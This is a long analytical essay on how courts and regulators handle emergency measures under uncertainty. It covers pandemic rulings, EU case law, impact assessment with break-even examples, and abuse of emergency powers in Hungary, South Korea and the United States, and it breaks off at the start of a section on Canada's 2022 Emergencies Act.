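The distinction between facts and norms is harder to apply. Rytter treats whether a threat exists and whether milder measures would work as mainly factual questions, and discrimination and balancing as normative ones. But in *South Bay*, the justices needed some view of how the virus spread to decide whether California had discriminated. Balancing also depends on how many lives a measure saves. The distinction works best when a court can rely on facts that the government already accepts, as it could with the British suspects.

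Rytter points out that the public interest weighs more in a crisis, so a harsh measure may pass the balancing step without any deference from the court. For example, a judge who upholds a curfew because she is convinced it will save thousands of lives is relying on her own assessment.

The case for insisting on fair procedure is stronger, because courts are most expert at hearing both sides. In *Al-Nashif v. Bulgaria* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a foreigner whom Bulgaria had detained and expelled as a danger to national security. The intelligence was secret, and he could not challenge it before an independent body. The court found that Bulgaria had violated his rights, without having to decide whether he was dangerous.

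Rytter concludes that courts more or less follow this pattern, but relies on selected cases, mostly from the European Court of Human Rights and a few northern European countries. Abiri and Guidi are more critical of how judges handled the pandemic. They say judges lacked recent precedents and reacted "incoherently and ineffectively". The two American church cases fit that description fairly well.

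### The EU court, which has no emergency doctrine

The European Court of Human Rights has a standard formula that national authorities are in principle better placed than an international judge to decide whether an emergency exists and how to respond. The Court of Justice of the European Union has no equivalent. Bellenghi's *Emergency in the Legal Reasoning of the Court of Justice* therefore examines three kinds of argument that governments, companies and EU institutions make when they invoke an emergency, and how each fares.

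The argument that an emergency itself justifies an exception to the law usually fails. When an Icelandic volcano grounded flights in 2010, Ryanair argued that the eruption was so extraordinary that the airline did not have to look after stranded passengers. The EU's Court of Justice replied that EU rules already covered extraordinary circumstances, however grave. It also rejected French rules that let travel companies offer credit notes instead of refunds during the pandemic.

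Courts usually accept the second argument, that an emergency justifies reading an existing power broadly or a prohibition narrowly. When Covid-19 arrived, EU law allowed countries to reintroduce border controls against serious threats to public policy or internal security, but did not mention public health. In *Nordic Info* (2023), a case about Belgian travel restrictions, the EU's Court of Justice held that a pandemic as serious as Covid-19 could qualify as such a threat.

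The third argument is that officials were entitled to take precautions under uncertainty. It also tends to succeed, even outside health and the environment, the fields where the precautionary principle normally applies. In 2017, for example, the court upheld a scheme for relocating asylum seekers that the Council could later extend to other countries if migration routes changed.

The difference between the first two arguments may matter less than it seems, because a government that would probably lose if it asked for an exception may get much the same result by asking for a generous interpretation of a power it already has. Bellenghi's ratings of "low" and "high" chances are judgments drawn from selected cases, not success rates.

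The relocation case also complicates Rytter's view of procedure. The Council needed unanimity to change the European Commission's proposal unless the Commission had amended it itself. The court accepted the presence of two Commission representatives at the meetings as evidence that the Commission had done so, and stressed the need for a rapid response. This was a remarkably lenient way to apply a voting rule that protected the outvoted countries. The court was much stricter in *Kadi* (2008), when the EU had frozen suspects' assets without telling them why. It seems to enforce procedural rules more strictly when individuals need them to defend themselves than when the rules govern relations between institutions.

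### How constitutional courts handled COVID-19 rules

Vyhnánek and colleagues compared pandemic rulings from several countries, mainly by constitutional and other high courts. They found that most courts deferred and that strict review of a measure's substance was "virtually non-existent". Belgium's Council of State, for instance, gave its government the widest possible discretion, and Canadian courts intervened only marginally.

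The study bases its argument on selected rulings and does not count cases, so it cannot show how often courts deferred. Its finding about strict review also applies only to constitutional courts that use proportionality. This excludes the American majority in the Brooklyn case, who demanded the least restrictive rule, and the lower German courts that struck down slaughterhouse tests and a barbecue ban. The ConstCovid database, described in *Central and Eastern Europe's Constitutional Review during Public Health Emergencies*, collects constitutional rulings on the pandemic from around the world, so better figures may now be possible.

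The study is more useful on semiprocedural review, a middle course in which judges keep the three steps of proportionality but examine the government's reasoning instead of deciding the right answer themselves. At the necessity step, a judge would ask whether officials had gathered reliable evidence about milder measures, seriously considered them, and kept looking for them as the science developed.

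In February 2021, the Czech Constitutional Court ruled against the government's closure of shops and services, which had 36 exceptions. The court accepted that limiting contact between people was reasonable, but the judges had repeatedly asked for the evidence behind this particular selection. The government cited foreign research showing that restaurants, gyms and cafés were risky, which did not explain why it had closed many other businesses. The court said it would expect less of a measure adopted "overnight", but by then the pandemic was almost a year old.

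Israel's Supreme Court used similar reasoning when it rejected a ban on demonstrating more than 1,000 metres from home. The court had an extra reason to be suspicious because the country was in a political crisis and the government stood to gain from fewer protests. In another case, about limits on entering the country, the government could not say how many citizens abroad wanted to return.

This middle course answers the argument from expertise better than either extreme, because judges can notice missing data even when they couldn't produce it themselves. But it takes time and can be burdensome. American courts have long required agencies to show that they took a "hard look" at a problem, and some scholars think the resulting paperwork has made rule-making slow and rigid.

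### Rulings that come too early or too late

A challenger can ask for interim relief, a temporary order that suspends a measure until the court has heard the whole case. Judges may have to decide within days, before either side has gathered much evidence, so the outcome depends heavily on which side has to prove its case. In *South Bay*, Roberts required the church to show that its rights were "indisputably clear", which is nearly impossible when the facts are uncertain.

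Germany's Federal Constitutional Court often instead compares the mistake of suspending a measure that later proves lawful with the mistake of leaving in force one that later proves unlawful. It refused to suspend the emergency-brake curfew on this basis in May 2021. This approach makes the uncertainty more explicit, and the comparison is essentially the same as in the worked example. But it still favours the government when the threat is large, and a refusal to suspend a measure should not count as approval of it.

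A full hearing produces better evidence but may come after the measure has ended. Governments can also change a measure while a case is under way. Shortly before the Brooklyn decision, New York's governor moved the affected areas into a category with looser limits, and the dissenting justices wanted to wait before ruling. Justice Gorsuch objected that the governor could tighten the rules again the next day. That risk is a good reason to decide such cases even after the restriction has lapsed, at least if officials could easily bring it back.

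In July 2021, Spain's Constitutional Court ruled on the country's first lockdown, which had ended more than a year earlier. The government had declared a "state of alarm" in March 2020 and ordered people to stay at home except for listed purposes. By six votes to five, the court held that the confinement was so severe that it suspended freedom of movement instead of limiting it. A suspension required a "state of exception", which parliament must authorise in advance. The court did not hold that the lockdown had been medically unnecessary.

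The ruling came too late to spare anyone the confinement, but it allowed people to contest fines for breaking the rules. The court ruled out compensation claims based solely on the finding that the lockdown was unconstitutional. In other cases, a late judgment can lead to compensation, and the next government can learn from it which procedure to use or what evidence it will need.

Judges also have less reason to defer once a measure has ended. They can examine the evidence without a deadline, and striking down an expired lockdown cannot cause a new wave of infections, although it may make a future government hesitate. But a government that expects a judgment in sixteen months has little reason to soften a measure now. An early provisional ruling that set a date for the government to return with better evidence would put more pressure on it.

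## Regulatory impact assessment in an emergency

A regulatory impact assessment is a structured estimate of the costs and benefits of different options, which officials normally make before they adopt a rule. It should also record the alternatives they considered, which a judge needs to decide whether a milder measure would have worked. Ireland requires an assessment for all proposed acts of parliament and for significant regulations. Its 2009 guidelines exempt emergency legislation, such as a law to stop the spread of a disease. The exemption saves time, but it covers the measures whose effects officials know least about.

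### The steps

*Precautionary Principle and Impact Assessment* (Arduin, 2024) lists the questions that the European Commission's guidelines require an assessment to answer, from what the problem is and what the options are to how officials will monitor the results. Consultation and outside scrutiny take place alongside the assessment. Suppose six market traders have caught a new strain of flu from live poultry, and a health ministry is considering closing the country's poultry markets for a month.

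| Step | In the example | What an emergency lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Six people are ill, and nobody knows whether the virus passes between people | Little |
| Baseline | What would happen if the ministry did nothing new | Data |
| Options | Close all the markets, close those in one province, test the birds, or do nothing | Little |
| Costs and benefits | The traders' lost income, compared with the infections avoided | Data, mainly on infections |
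| Consultation | Ask traders, vets and customers | Time |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent reviewers check the estimates | Time |
| Later evaluation | Compare the results with the forecast | Little, if officials collect data from the start |

Estimating the baseline is probably the hardest step. If customers are frightened, many will stay away from the markets whatever the ministry does. An official who credits the closure with every infection avoided that month will overstate its benefit.

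Listing the options takes an afternoon and hardly any data. Courts need this step most, because the necessity test compares the measure with milder ones. A ministry that has no time for a proper comparison can still record which options it considered and why it preferred one.

An emergency leaves no time for a full consultation, since the European Commission's public questionnaires normally stay open for twelve weeks. But officials who spent a day telephoning traders at live bird markets might learn that the traders would sell from their homes if the markets closed, which could spread the virus further. Evaluating the measure afterwards matters more than usual in an emergency, because the forecast of its effects was so poor. The chance to do so is easily lost if nobody records infections near the markets in the week before they close.

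### Break-even analysis

The invented month-long restriction, which was worth its cost if the chance of the threat was above one in thirty, was a simple case of break-even analysis. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends the method for costs and benefits that agencies cannot quantify. For a measure against an uncertain threat, the formula is:

**Break-even probability = cost of the measure ÷ (loss if the threat is real × share of that loss the measure prevents)**

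Suppose that closing the markets costs €30 million and an epidemic would cause €2 billion in losses. Whether the closure is worth its cost then depends on how much of those losses it would prevent.

| Share of the loss prevented | Break-even probability | If the closure costs €60 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 60% |
| 25% | 6% | 12% |
| 50% | 3% | 6% |

The ministry only has to judge whether the chance of an epidemic is above or below 6%. This is easier than estimating the exact chance, and outside experts can debate the answer.

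The same approach works for a harm that nobody has priced. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) adapts one of Sunstein's examples, a project with benefits of $60 million and quantifiable costs of $55 million. The project would be a bad idea only if the unquantified harm exceeded $5 million. Officials may be able to judge whether the harm exceeds that amount, even if they cannot estimate it exactly.

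Sunstein suggests looking for upper and lower bounds and, where there are none, for comparable cases that already have a value. *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*, a reply to his article, gives one benchmark, the value that American agencies place on preventing one death, which was then about $9 million. Sunstein concedes that without either bounds or comparisons, the method may be little more than a hunch. He still thinks it useful for showing which information is missing and under what conditions the benefits would justify the costs.

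In an emergency, the share of the loss that a measure would prevent is often as uncertain as the threat. If that share could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, the break-even probability ranges from 30% down to 3%. An official who wants to close the markets can pick the row that best supports closing them, so an honest assessment would include the whole table.

The formula also compares the measure only with doing nothing. Suppose that testing the birds would cost €5 million and prevent 20% of the loss, while closing the markets would prevent 25%. If the chance of an epidemic is 10%, closing the markets prevents an average loss of €50 million and costs €30 million, so it passes. Testing prevents an average loss of €40 million and costs €5 million, so its net benefit is €35 million, compared with €20 million for closing. Closing costs €25 million more than testing and prevents another 5% of the loss,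 or €100 million, so it is better than testing only if the chance of an epidemic is above 25%. A ministry that reports the 6% threshold but not the 25% one leaves out the comparison that a court needs when it examines necessity.

### Irish school closures

Arduin studied three decisions about Irish schools during the pandemic.

The prime minister announced the first school closure on 12 March 2020, initially for two weeks, on the advice of the National Public Health Emergency Team. The government extended it until the end of the school year. Also on 12 March, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), an EU agency, reported considerable uncertainty about how much children spread the virus and how much closing schools would help. It also predicted that without strong measures most European countries would run out of intensive-care capacity by the end of the month. Officials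 relied on what they knew about school closures in influenza pandemics. Arduin found no written regulation ordering the closure.

The second decision was to reopen the schools in the autumn of 2020 and keep them open during the national lockdown that began in October. By then the ECDC had reported that transmission between children in schools was uncommon. It had also described the harm from closures, including wider inequality, more pupils dropping out and more domestic violence. In its reopening plan, the government called for balancing caution against children's education.

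The third decision reversed the second. On 30 December the emergency team advised reopening after the Christmas holiday, because the known harm to children from closure outweighed the risk. On 5 January 2021 the chief medical officer advised keeping schools closed. In his letter, he repeated that schools were safe in themselves, but said that infections had reached unprecedented levels and that full reopening would lead to too many people moving around. Most pupils stayed at home until March or April.

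Arduin defends the first closure as a reasonable use of maximin, and thinks an ordinary cost-benefit analysis also supported it. She praises the second decision for combining precaution with a form of assessment. In her view, the third used maximin again when the uncertainty was much smaller, and contradicted the government's own cost-benefit advice. Because it aimed to suppress the virus, it gave too little weight to effects outside the epidemic, such as lost education, how unequally that loss fell on children, and its long-term consequences.

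Her criticism of the January closure is partly right. The advice did not simply ignore the comparison, because the danger had grown since December and crowded buses could matter even if classrooms were safe. But an assessment of options is supposed to estimate how much movement the closure would prevent and whether closing something else would prevent as much, and officials do not seem to have done either.

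Her evidence for the other two decisions is thinner. She infers the autumn assessment from the wording of the plan and from the result, and acknowledges that no written trace of it exists. Without a document, nobody can tell whether the decision rested on a careful comparison or a sensible guess. The claim that the first closure passed a cost-benefit test depends on treating its costs as fairly low, although it lasted more than three months. According to the ECDC, research on influenza pandemics and summer breaks had already documented how closures affect children's health and well-being.

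The study also makes a more general argument that does not depend on how it grades these decisions. An assessment makes a government that acts without proof compare several actions and look for the harm each would cause. It also gives ministers under pressure to do something dramatic a reason to pause, and leaves a record that a court can review. Precaution also improves the assessment, because it stops officials from treating a missing number as zero.

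### Exemptions for urgent measures

During the pandemic, British law required ministers to account for what new regulations cost businesses, but it exempted rules due to last less than a year. Ministers issued England's first lockdown regulations in March 2020 without an impact assessment. That was excusable in the first week, but they kept issuing restrictions without one. Before a vote on regional restrictions that December, members of parliament demanded an assessment. In an analysis published the day before the vote, the government said officials could not forecast the precise economic effect of particular restrictions.

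In July 2021 the House of Commons approved compulsory vaccination for care-home workers in England before ministers had published an estimate of how many might leave their jobs. The estimate, published later, was about 40,000. Ministers had been consulting on the policy since April, so a lack of time does not explain the delay.

As written, the American exemptions are narrower. An agency may skip public comment if it has "good cause", for instance because waiting would be impracticable. An executive order also requires agencies to send a White House office an analysis of the costs and benefits of their most expensive rules. In an emergency, they must still notify the office and follow the procedure as far as practicable. When the workplace safety agency OSHA ordered large employers to require vaccination or weekly testing in November 2021, it used its emergency power but still estimated that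 the rule would save more than 6,500 lives in six months. The Supreme Court blocked the rule because it thought OSHA's powers covered dangers at work, not public health in general.

The European Commission's "Better Regulation" rules require an impact assessment when a proposal is likely to have significant effects and the Commission has a choice of policies. Officials can obtain an exemption for "political urgency", which the rules do not define. They must then publish, within three months of the proposal, an analytical document that sets out the evidence and estimated costs.

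### The Ombudsman's findings

The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about how EU institutions behave but cannot overturn their decisions. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025), issued that November, examined three sets of proposals that the Commission had called urgent and presented without impact assessments:

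- In November 2023 it proposed two laws against the smuggling of migrants. It said that urgent operational needs left it little or no choice about one of them, and gave no reason at all for the other. Neither had become law two years later.
- In March 2024, after farmers' protests in several countries, it proposed relaxing environmental conditions in the Common Agricultural Policy. The change became law within two months. The document setting out the evidence appeared seven months after that.
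- In February 2025 it proposed weakening companies' duties to check their supply chains for environmental and human rights abuses. It called competitiveness a matter of "critical urgency", though its website described the same programme as a priority.

The Ombudsman found no written record of the decision to grant an exemption in the first two cases, and found only an email that gave no reasons in the third. On the farming proposal, the Commission had consulted four farming organisations and no environmental ones. On the supply-chain proposal, it gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment. The Ombudsman concluded that the failings together amounted to maladministration, and warned that under the Commission's interpretation, any situation could count as urgent if its political leaders said so.

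The Commission replied that the rules were not legally binding, that it had enough evidence from earlier assessments and other sources, and that each case was objectively urgent. The violence at some of the farmers' protests gives some support to the claim of urgency. However, the Commission was proposing laws that other institutions still had to debate, not imposing immediate restrictions, and none of the three cases resembles a sudden epidemic. The findings are therefore of little help in judging whether an assessment is possible in a real emergency, but they are good evidence that officials will apply an undefined exemption too broadly.

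### What the Commission changed in 2026

The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (April 2026) says that a matter is urgent when the EU must act swiftly to avert significant harm, fulfil legal obligations or "seize a critical opportunity". To distinguish urgency from convenience, officials will consider whether there is a shock or crisis, what would happen without immediate action, whether any legal deadlines apply, and whether the "political context" makes urgent action necessary.

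Urgent proposals with significant effects should now have an impact assessment where feasible. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's assessments, will review it and make recommendations in the time available. The public can normally respond to a call for evidence. If even this would take too long, the commissioner responsible may grant an exemption. Officials must then record the reasons and publish a shorter analysis within three months. This analysis must at least define the problem, describe the chosen approach, and set out the main effects, including costs and benefits.

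The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) closed the cases in June. The Ombudsman welcomed the commitment to record exemptions but called "political context" too vague. The Ombudsman also noted that three months may be too long when a law can pass in two, and that the new procedure seemed to cover exemptions requested by departments, whereas in the three cases the instruction had come from above. The Commission had not yet revised the detailed guidelines.

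Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026) contrasted the plan with earlier reforms that had gradually tightened procedural discipline. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, supported simpler rules in *Better regulation does not mean deregulation* (2026) but asked for stronger evidence, clearer safeguards and more democratic scrutiny.

The change is an improvement, mainly because an exemption now requires a record. Its worst gap is that the shorter analysis does not have to cover the alternatives. A reader would learn what the Commission chose and what it expected to happen, but perhaps not whether a milder measure would have worked as well.

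### Is the tool biased, or do governments skip it?

Some critics think that impact assessment is the wrong tool for uncertain dangers, because it favours effects that are easy to count, such as the cost of a filter, over those with no market price, such as a child's health. When the EPA limited mercury and other toxic emissions from American power plants, it expected the limits to cost $9.6 billion a year. It valued the benefits of reducing mercury at only about $5 million, because it had priced only the harm to children whose mothers ate contaminated fish during pregnancy. The rule's other benefits were far larger, but in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) the Supreme Court contrasted the cost with the mercury figure, and ruled that the agency should have considered cost before deciding to regulate.

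The bias towards effects that are easy to count does not always favour inaction. During the pandemic, it favoured restrictions, because governments published infections and deaths every day but published no daily figure for the harm to children who stopped reading. The obvious remedy is to list the unpriced effects on both sides next to the priced ones, and to use break-even analysis to calculate how large the unpriced effects would have to be to change the result. Researchers can also eventually price some of these effects, as they have done with many benefits that agencies once called unquantifiable.

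Others reply that the tool fails because governments do not use it when it matters. On this view, officials should write a short assessment when they issue an emergency order and update it every few weeks. For the poultry markets, two pages would be enough at first to state the problem, three or four options, the break-even table, the harm to traders, and the finding that would make the ministry reopen the markets. Two weeks later, the ministry would replace its guesses with what it had learned.

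The record in Ireland, Britain and Brussels fits this second explanation better. Officials there mostly produced no assessments or produced them late, even when they had months to prepare, rather than producing full assessments that undervalued some harm. A short assessment also meets the objection that people could die during the wait for a full one, because the order can take effect the same day.

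A quick assessment, updated as the emergency continues, would not work automatically. The people best able to write it are also the busiest, and by the fourth update they may be copying the third. Officials who have already chosen a measure can also select figures to support it. A small outside body that published its comments on each version would help with both problems. There is little evidence so far that quick assessments change decisions, but a government loses very little by trying them.

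### Assessments in court

Judges can use an impact assessment without doing the economic analysis themselves. In *Vodafone* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice upheld a cap on mobile roaming charges, relying partly on the Commission's assessment of the alternatives. The same year, in *Volker und Markus Schecke*, the Court struck down rules requiring online publication of the names of people who received farm subsidies, because the institutions had not shown that they had considered less intrusive ways to inform the public.

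In 2018 the EU's General Court applied similar reasoning to precautionary measures in two cases about pesticides suspected of harming bees. As Arduin explains, the court held that the precautionary principle itself obliged the Commission to assess the effects of a restriction and compare them with those of doing nothing. The assessment did not have to be a formal report. In *Bayer CropScience*, the court was satisfied that the Commission had done this. In *BASF*, the Commission could produce no evidence that it had, and it lost on its restrictions on the insecticide fipronil. The court did not find that fipronil was safe for bees, and a decision may be right even when a missing assessment is evidence that it was made carelessly.

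A complete impact assessment file does not show that the decision was sound. The Court of Justice generally checks whether the institutions followed the required steps, not whether their data were reliable, so a thorough assessment based on a bad forecast may pass. Officials may also have written the file to justify a choice that ministers had already made. Judges can look for signs of this, such as an analysis dated after the announcement or alternatives that nobody would have chosen.

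A measure's actual effects can be a better guide for a court than the assessment made beforehand. The Netherlands required some drunk drivers to install a lock that stops a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. When an offender challenged the scheme, the country's highest administrative court looked at what had happened in other cases and ruled the scheme disproportionate. The locks had cost people much more than the legislature expected, and those who could not afford one lost their licence for five years. In an emergency, a judge may learn more from a few weeks of such evidence than from the original forecast, provided somebody has collected it.

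## How political leaders abuse emergency powers

A leader abuses emergency powers by using them for a purpose, to an extent or for a length of time that the emergency does not justify. This can happen even when the emergency is real, as when a president uses an earthquake that killed thousands as a reason to close hostile newspapers. Judges and impact assessors can, with some difficulty, review the measures of a government that is honestly unsure of the facts, but their task is harder when the government deliberately misleads them.

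### Abuse and honest error

Even a sensible policy of acting under uncertainty will produce many needless orders, as in the hypothetical example of a month-long restriction. A needless order is an honest error if officials believed, on the information they had, that the emergency justified it, and were ready to lift it if they learned otherwise. It is abuse if they knew the emergency did not justify it or deliberately avoided finding out.

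Outsiders cannot directly observe a minister's motives for an emergency measure, so they have to infer them from conduct. They can ask whether the government's own advisers supported the measure, whether it was plausibly connected to the danger, and who gained from it. They can also look at how the government behaved once the danger faded or a court ruled against it.

Abuse of emergency powers is different from illegality. When Hungary declared a "state of danger" in March 2020, its constitution allowed one for natural disasters and industrial accidents but did not mention pandemics. Gárdos-Orosz and Burján conclude in *From Constitutional Risk Management to Constitutional Risk Management (Emergency Law Misuse)* (2025) that the declaration was formally unconstitutional. This alone is weak evidence of bad faith, since the virus was real and governments all over Europe were taking emergency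 measures. A leader with a large enough majority can also make an abuse legal by changing the law first.

### Four forms of abuse

| Form | What the leader does | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False pretext | Invents an emergency or grossly exaggerates one | Advice and intelligence from before the declaration |
| Stretching | Uses a power granted for a real emergency to pursue some other aim | The connection between the measure and the danger |
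| Prolonging | Keeps the power after the emergency has passed | The reasons for each renewal |
| Entrenchment | Uses the power to weaken rivals, courts or elections | Who loses from the measure |

These forms of abuse often occur together. Entrenchment is usually the most dangerous because it weakens the institutions that could correct the other three, such as elections, which can bring in a new government that repeals a needless tax.

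### Why uncertainty helps the abuser

A dishonest leader can invent a threat and cite the precautionary principle to justify emergency measures against it, because even unproven dangers are hard to disprove. If the predicted attack never comes, the leader can take credit for preventing it. The evidence may also be secret or come from agencies that the leader controls.

Even if most governments are honest, many emergency declarations can be false, because grave threats are rare and a few dishonest leaders can account for a large share of declarations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country faces a grave threat in 5% of years. Out of 100 governments, 90 declare an emergency only when there is a threat, and ten declare one every year. In an average year, the 90 honest governments make 4.5 declarations and the other ten make ten, of which only 0.5 coincide with a real threat. Nearly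 two-thirds of all declarations are then false. Few real leaders declare an emergency every year, so this example exaggerates the problem. Still, the honesty of most governments is not a good reason for a court to defer to every declaration.

Uncertainty shields false pretexts and prolonged emergencies from review much more than it shields the other two forms of abuse. A judge needs a forecast to decide whether a war in a neighboring country still threatens the economy. But Hungary's government also used an emergency decree to change the rules for making wine, and anyone can see without a forecast that those rules have little to do with the war.

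### Hungary: from a migration crisis to rule by decree

Mészáros (2024), in *How Misuse of Emergency Powers Dismantled the Rule of Law in Hungary*, traces the misuse to 2015, when large numbers of asylum seekers were arriving. Parliament, dominated by Viktor Orbán's governing parties, created a special migration emergency by ordinary statute, outside the constitution's chapter on emergencies and its guarantees. The government could declare this emergency if, for example, an average of more than 500 asylum seekers a day arrived over a month, or if migration directly threatened public security in a single municipality. It could renew the emergency after six months only if such conditions still applied. According to Mészáros, they had not applied for years, but the government kept renewing it.

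The constitutional state of danger, declared on 11 March 2020, gave the government much wider powers, including the power to override acts of parliament by decree. Each decree was supposed to lapse after 15 days unless parliament extended it. At the end of March, parliament approved all such decrees for as long as the state of danger lasted, including ones the government had not yet written.

In June 2020 two leading politicians of the governing party announced that the special powers were over. According to Telex's *They announced the end of the special legal order five years ago* (2025), they mocked the left for claiming the powers would last forever. Parliament had meanwhile added a new "medical emergency" to ordinary law, and the state of danger was back by November. The government kept it through the summer of 2021, after lifting nearly all restrictions on the public. That year it also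 exempted several mass events from its limits on gatherings, including a hunting exhibition attended by 616,000 people, by the government's count.

Hungary's government used the war in Ukraine as a new justification for emergency powers. For three months after the Russian invasion in February 2022, it issued decrees about the war under the state of danger it had declared for Covid-19. In May parliament amended the constitution to allow a state of danger because of a war in a neighbouring country, and the government declared one immediately. From that November, parliament could extend it by up to 180 days at a time, with no limit on the number of extensions. Horváth (2026), in *Government by Decree*, compared the last three extension laws and found them almost identical. Each gave the justification that the war and its consequences in Hungary "have not changed in the recent period". Hungary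 and Ukraine were the only European countries to declare a constitutional emergency over the war.

Horváth also examined all 3,160 government decrees issued between March 2020 and the end of 2024. Of these, 1,081 were emergency decrees, and 455 of those departed from an act of parliament. More than a hundred had no discernible connection with the pandemic or the war. Gárdos-Orosz and Burján cite a special tax on hop-on-hop-off buses and limits on teachers' right to strike as examples. The European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026) adds a June 2025 decree that stopped banks from removing cash machines.

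These numbers are strong evidence that the government stretched its emergency powers, but they also suggest that the crises were more than pretexts. Only about one emergency decree in ten was plainly unrelated to the crisis, and the government issued more emergency decrees when the crisis was worse. Emergency decrees outnumbered ordinary ones in the first wave of the pandemic but made up less than a fifth of all decrees in the last nine months of 2024. The government rarely explained what a decree was for, so many of the others may still have had only a weak connection to the crisis.

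The government did not obviously need the decrees, since it had the two-thirds majority to pass almost any law it wanted. Mészáros suggests that decrees were faster and spared ministers awkward questions from the opposition. Some decrees also hurt political rivals. In 2020 the government redirected vehicle tax revenue from local authorities to a central epidemic fund. In February 2026, two months before an election, it used a decree to end lawsuits that Budapest and at least three other cities had brought over a tax they had to pay to the central government. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), opposition parties or independents led every city that had sued.

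### The failure of judicial review in Hungary

Hungary's Constitutional Court stayed open throughout the pandemic, as the constitution requires. Gárdos-Orosz and Burján report that it upheld every pandemic regulation it reviewed. In one case, the police had fined protesters who stayed in their cars, displayed banners and honked. The court said it could not assess whether the ban on assemblies was necessary for public health, and dismissed the complaints. This was a poor case for deference, because protesters in closed cars can hardly infect each other.

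The court did not rule on the substance of any emergency decree in 2025. According to the European Commission, the court considered 24 cases, rejected nine on formal grounds and dropped the other 15 because the government had already repealed the disputed rule. A government may therefore avoid ever having to defend a decree in court if it replaces its decrees often enough. Horváth points out that the governing majority had also elected all the judges.

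On 6 May 2026, 24 days after Orbán lost the election, the court annulled the part of the decree that had ended the cities' lawsuits. The timing suggests that the judges could have resisted sooner, but a single ruling is weak evidence, and the application had reached them only in February.

### Hungary after the 2026 election

Emergency rule may have weakened Orbán's opponents, but Péter Magyar's Tisza party still defeated his government, winning 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament. The state of danger lapsed on 13 May.

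XpatLoop's *Extension of Wartime State of Emergency in Hungary Requested by Magyar* (2026) reported that Magyar had asked the outgoing government to extend Hungary's state of emergency to the end of May because at least 160 legal provisions depended on it. Instead, parliament passed a law on 9 May that turned emergency decrees into ordinary legislation, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary 6 year state of emergency ends*. Some of these rules were useful, such as those giving farmers more time to make payments after frost or drought. Orbán's majority had already written most of its emergency measures into statute, so they no longer depended on a state of emergency.

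In July Hungary's new parliament amended the constitution to restore the Constitutional Court's full jurisdiction. According to Wahl (2026), in *Hungary*, the same amendment brought back an age limit of 70, which removed four of the judges from 1 September. In June parliament had also raised the limit on bills it could pass without a general debate in the full chamber from four to ten per half-year. The government used to criticise shortcuts of this kind, though it has some reason to hurry because it is repairing 16 years of damage.

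Hungary's migration emergency also outlasted Orbán. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) reported that Magyar's government had extended it to 31 December, although the conditions for it were absent. The new government prolonged the emergency even though it appears to be dismantling much of the old system, which suggests that leaders who are not would-be autocrats can also find inherited emergency powers convenient.

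### South Korea: six hours of martial law

Late on 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. The country's constitution allows martial law when the army is needed to keep order in a war or a comparable national emergency. Yoon spoke of "anti-state forces" sympathetic to North Korea, but his more specific complaints were that the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, had cut his budget and kept trying to impeach his officials.

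The martial law command banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and took control of the media. Soldiers went to the Assembly and the National Election Commission. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 of the 300 legislators, some of whom had climbed fences to get into the chamber, voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn.

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April 2025. He argued that he had declared martial law only to warn the public about the opposition's conduct, and had sent troops to the election commission to check its computers for weaknesses. The court held that the country had not faced the kind of emergency the constitution requires, and that a president may not use martial law as a warning. In February 2026 a Seoul court convicted Yoon of leading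 an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison, and he appealed.

This case, the clearest of the four, combines a false pretext with an attempt at entrenchment. The judges did not have to estimate an uncertain danger, because the budget dispute had taken place in public. A deadlock between a president and a parliament also falls outside Ondřejek and Horák's definition of an emergency. Even if North Korean agents had been active that night, stopping legislators from voting would not have helped against them.

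### The United States: tariffs as an emergency measure

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets an American president regulate imports and other transactions to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. It forbids using these powers for any other purpose. In February 2025 President Donald Trump invoked it to impose tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. He cited illegal drugs for all three countries, and also migration for Canada and Mexico. In April he used it to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country, citing America's trade deficits.

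The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, on 20 February 2026, that the Act does not authorise any tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them, which the constitution gives to Congress. Because this settled the case, the Court did not decide whether the deficits were an emergency or why Trump had acted, so the ruling leaves open whether the tariffs were an abuse of emergency powers.

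There is fairly strong evidence that Trump stretched the meaning of "emergency" to impose tariffs. The United States had run a goods deficit every year for about half a century, and his own order called the deficits "persistent", so they were hardly sudden. In July 2025 he added a 40% tariff on many goods from Brazil, partly because Brazil was prosecuting his ally Jair Bolsonaro, its former president. The United States was selling more to Brazil than it bought.

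Trump's defenders can point out that drug overdoses were killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. Three justices thought the Act allowed tariffs, so his reading was not absurd. Earlier presidents had also used the Act freely, and an emergency declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force. These arguments are strongest for the drug tariffs and weak for the tariff on Brazil, which Trump justified partly by citing a criminal trial that posed no threat to the United States.

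The case also shows that a court can sometimes rule on an emergency measure without deciding how serious the threat is. The judges had to decide only what the statute allowed, not whether the deficits were dangerous, which economists could have argued about for years. After the ruling, Trump turned to a different law, which lets a president impose tariffs of up to 15% for 150 days, or longer if Congress extends them.

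### Canada: unlawful use without evident bad faith

In late January 2022, truck drivers and others protesting against pandemic rules blocked the centre of Ottawa. Other groups blocked border crossings, including the bridge that carries about a quarter of Canada's trade with the United States. On 14 February, Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency under the Emergencies Act of 1988, which no government had used before. The government banned some assemblies, required towing companies to remove vehicles, and ordered banks to freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. The police cleared Ottawa within days, and the government ended the emergency on 23 February.

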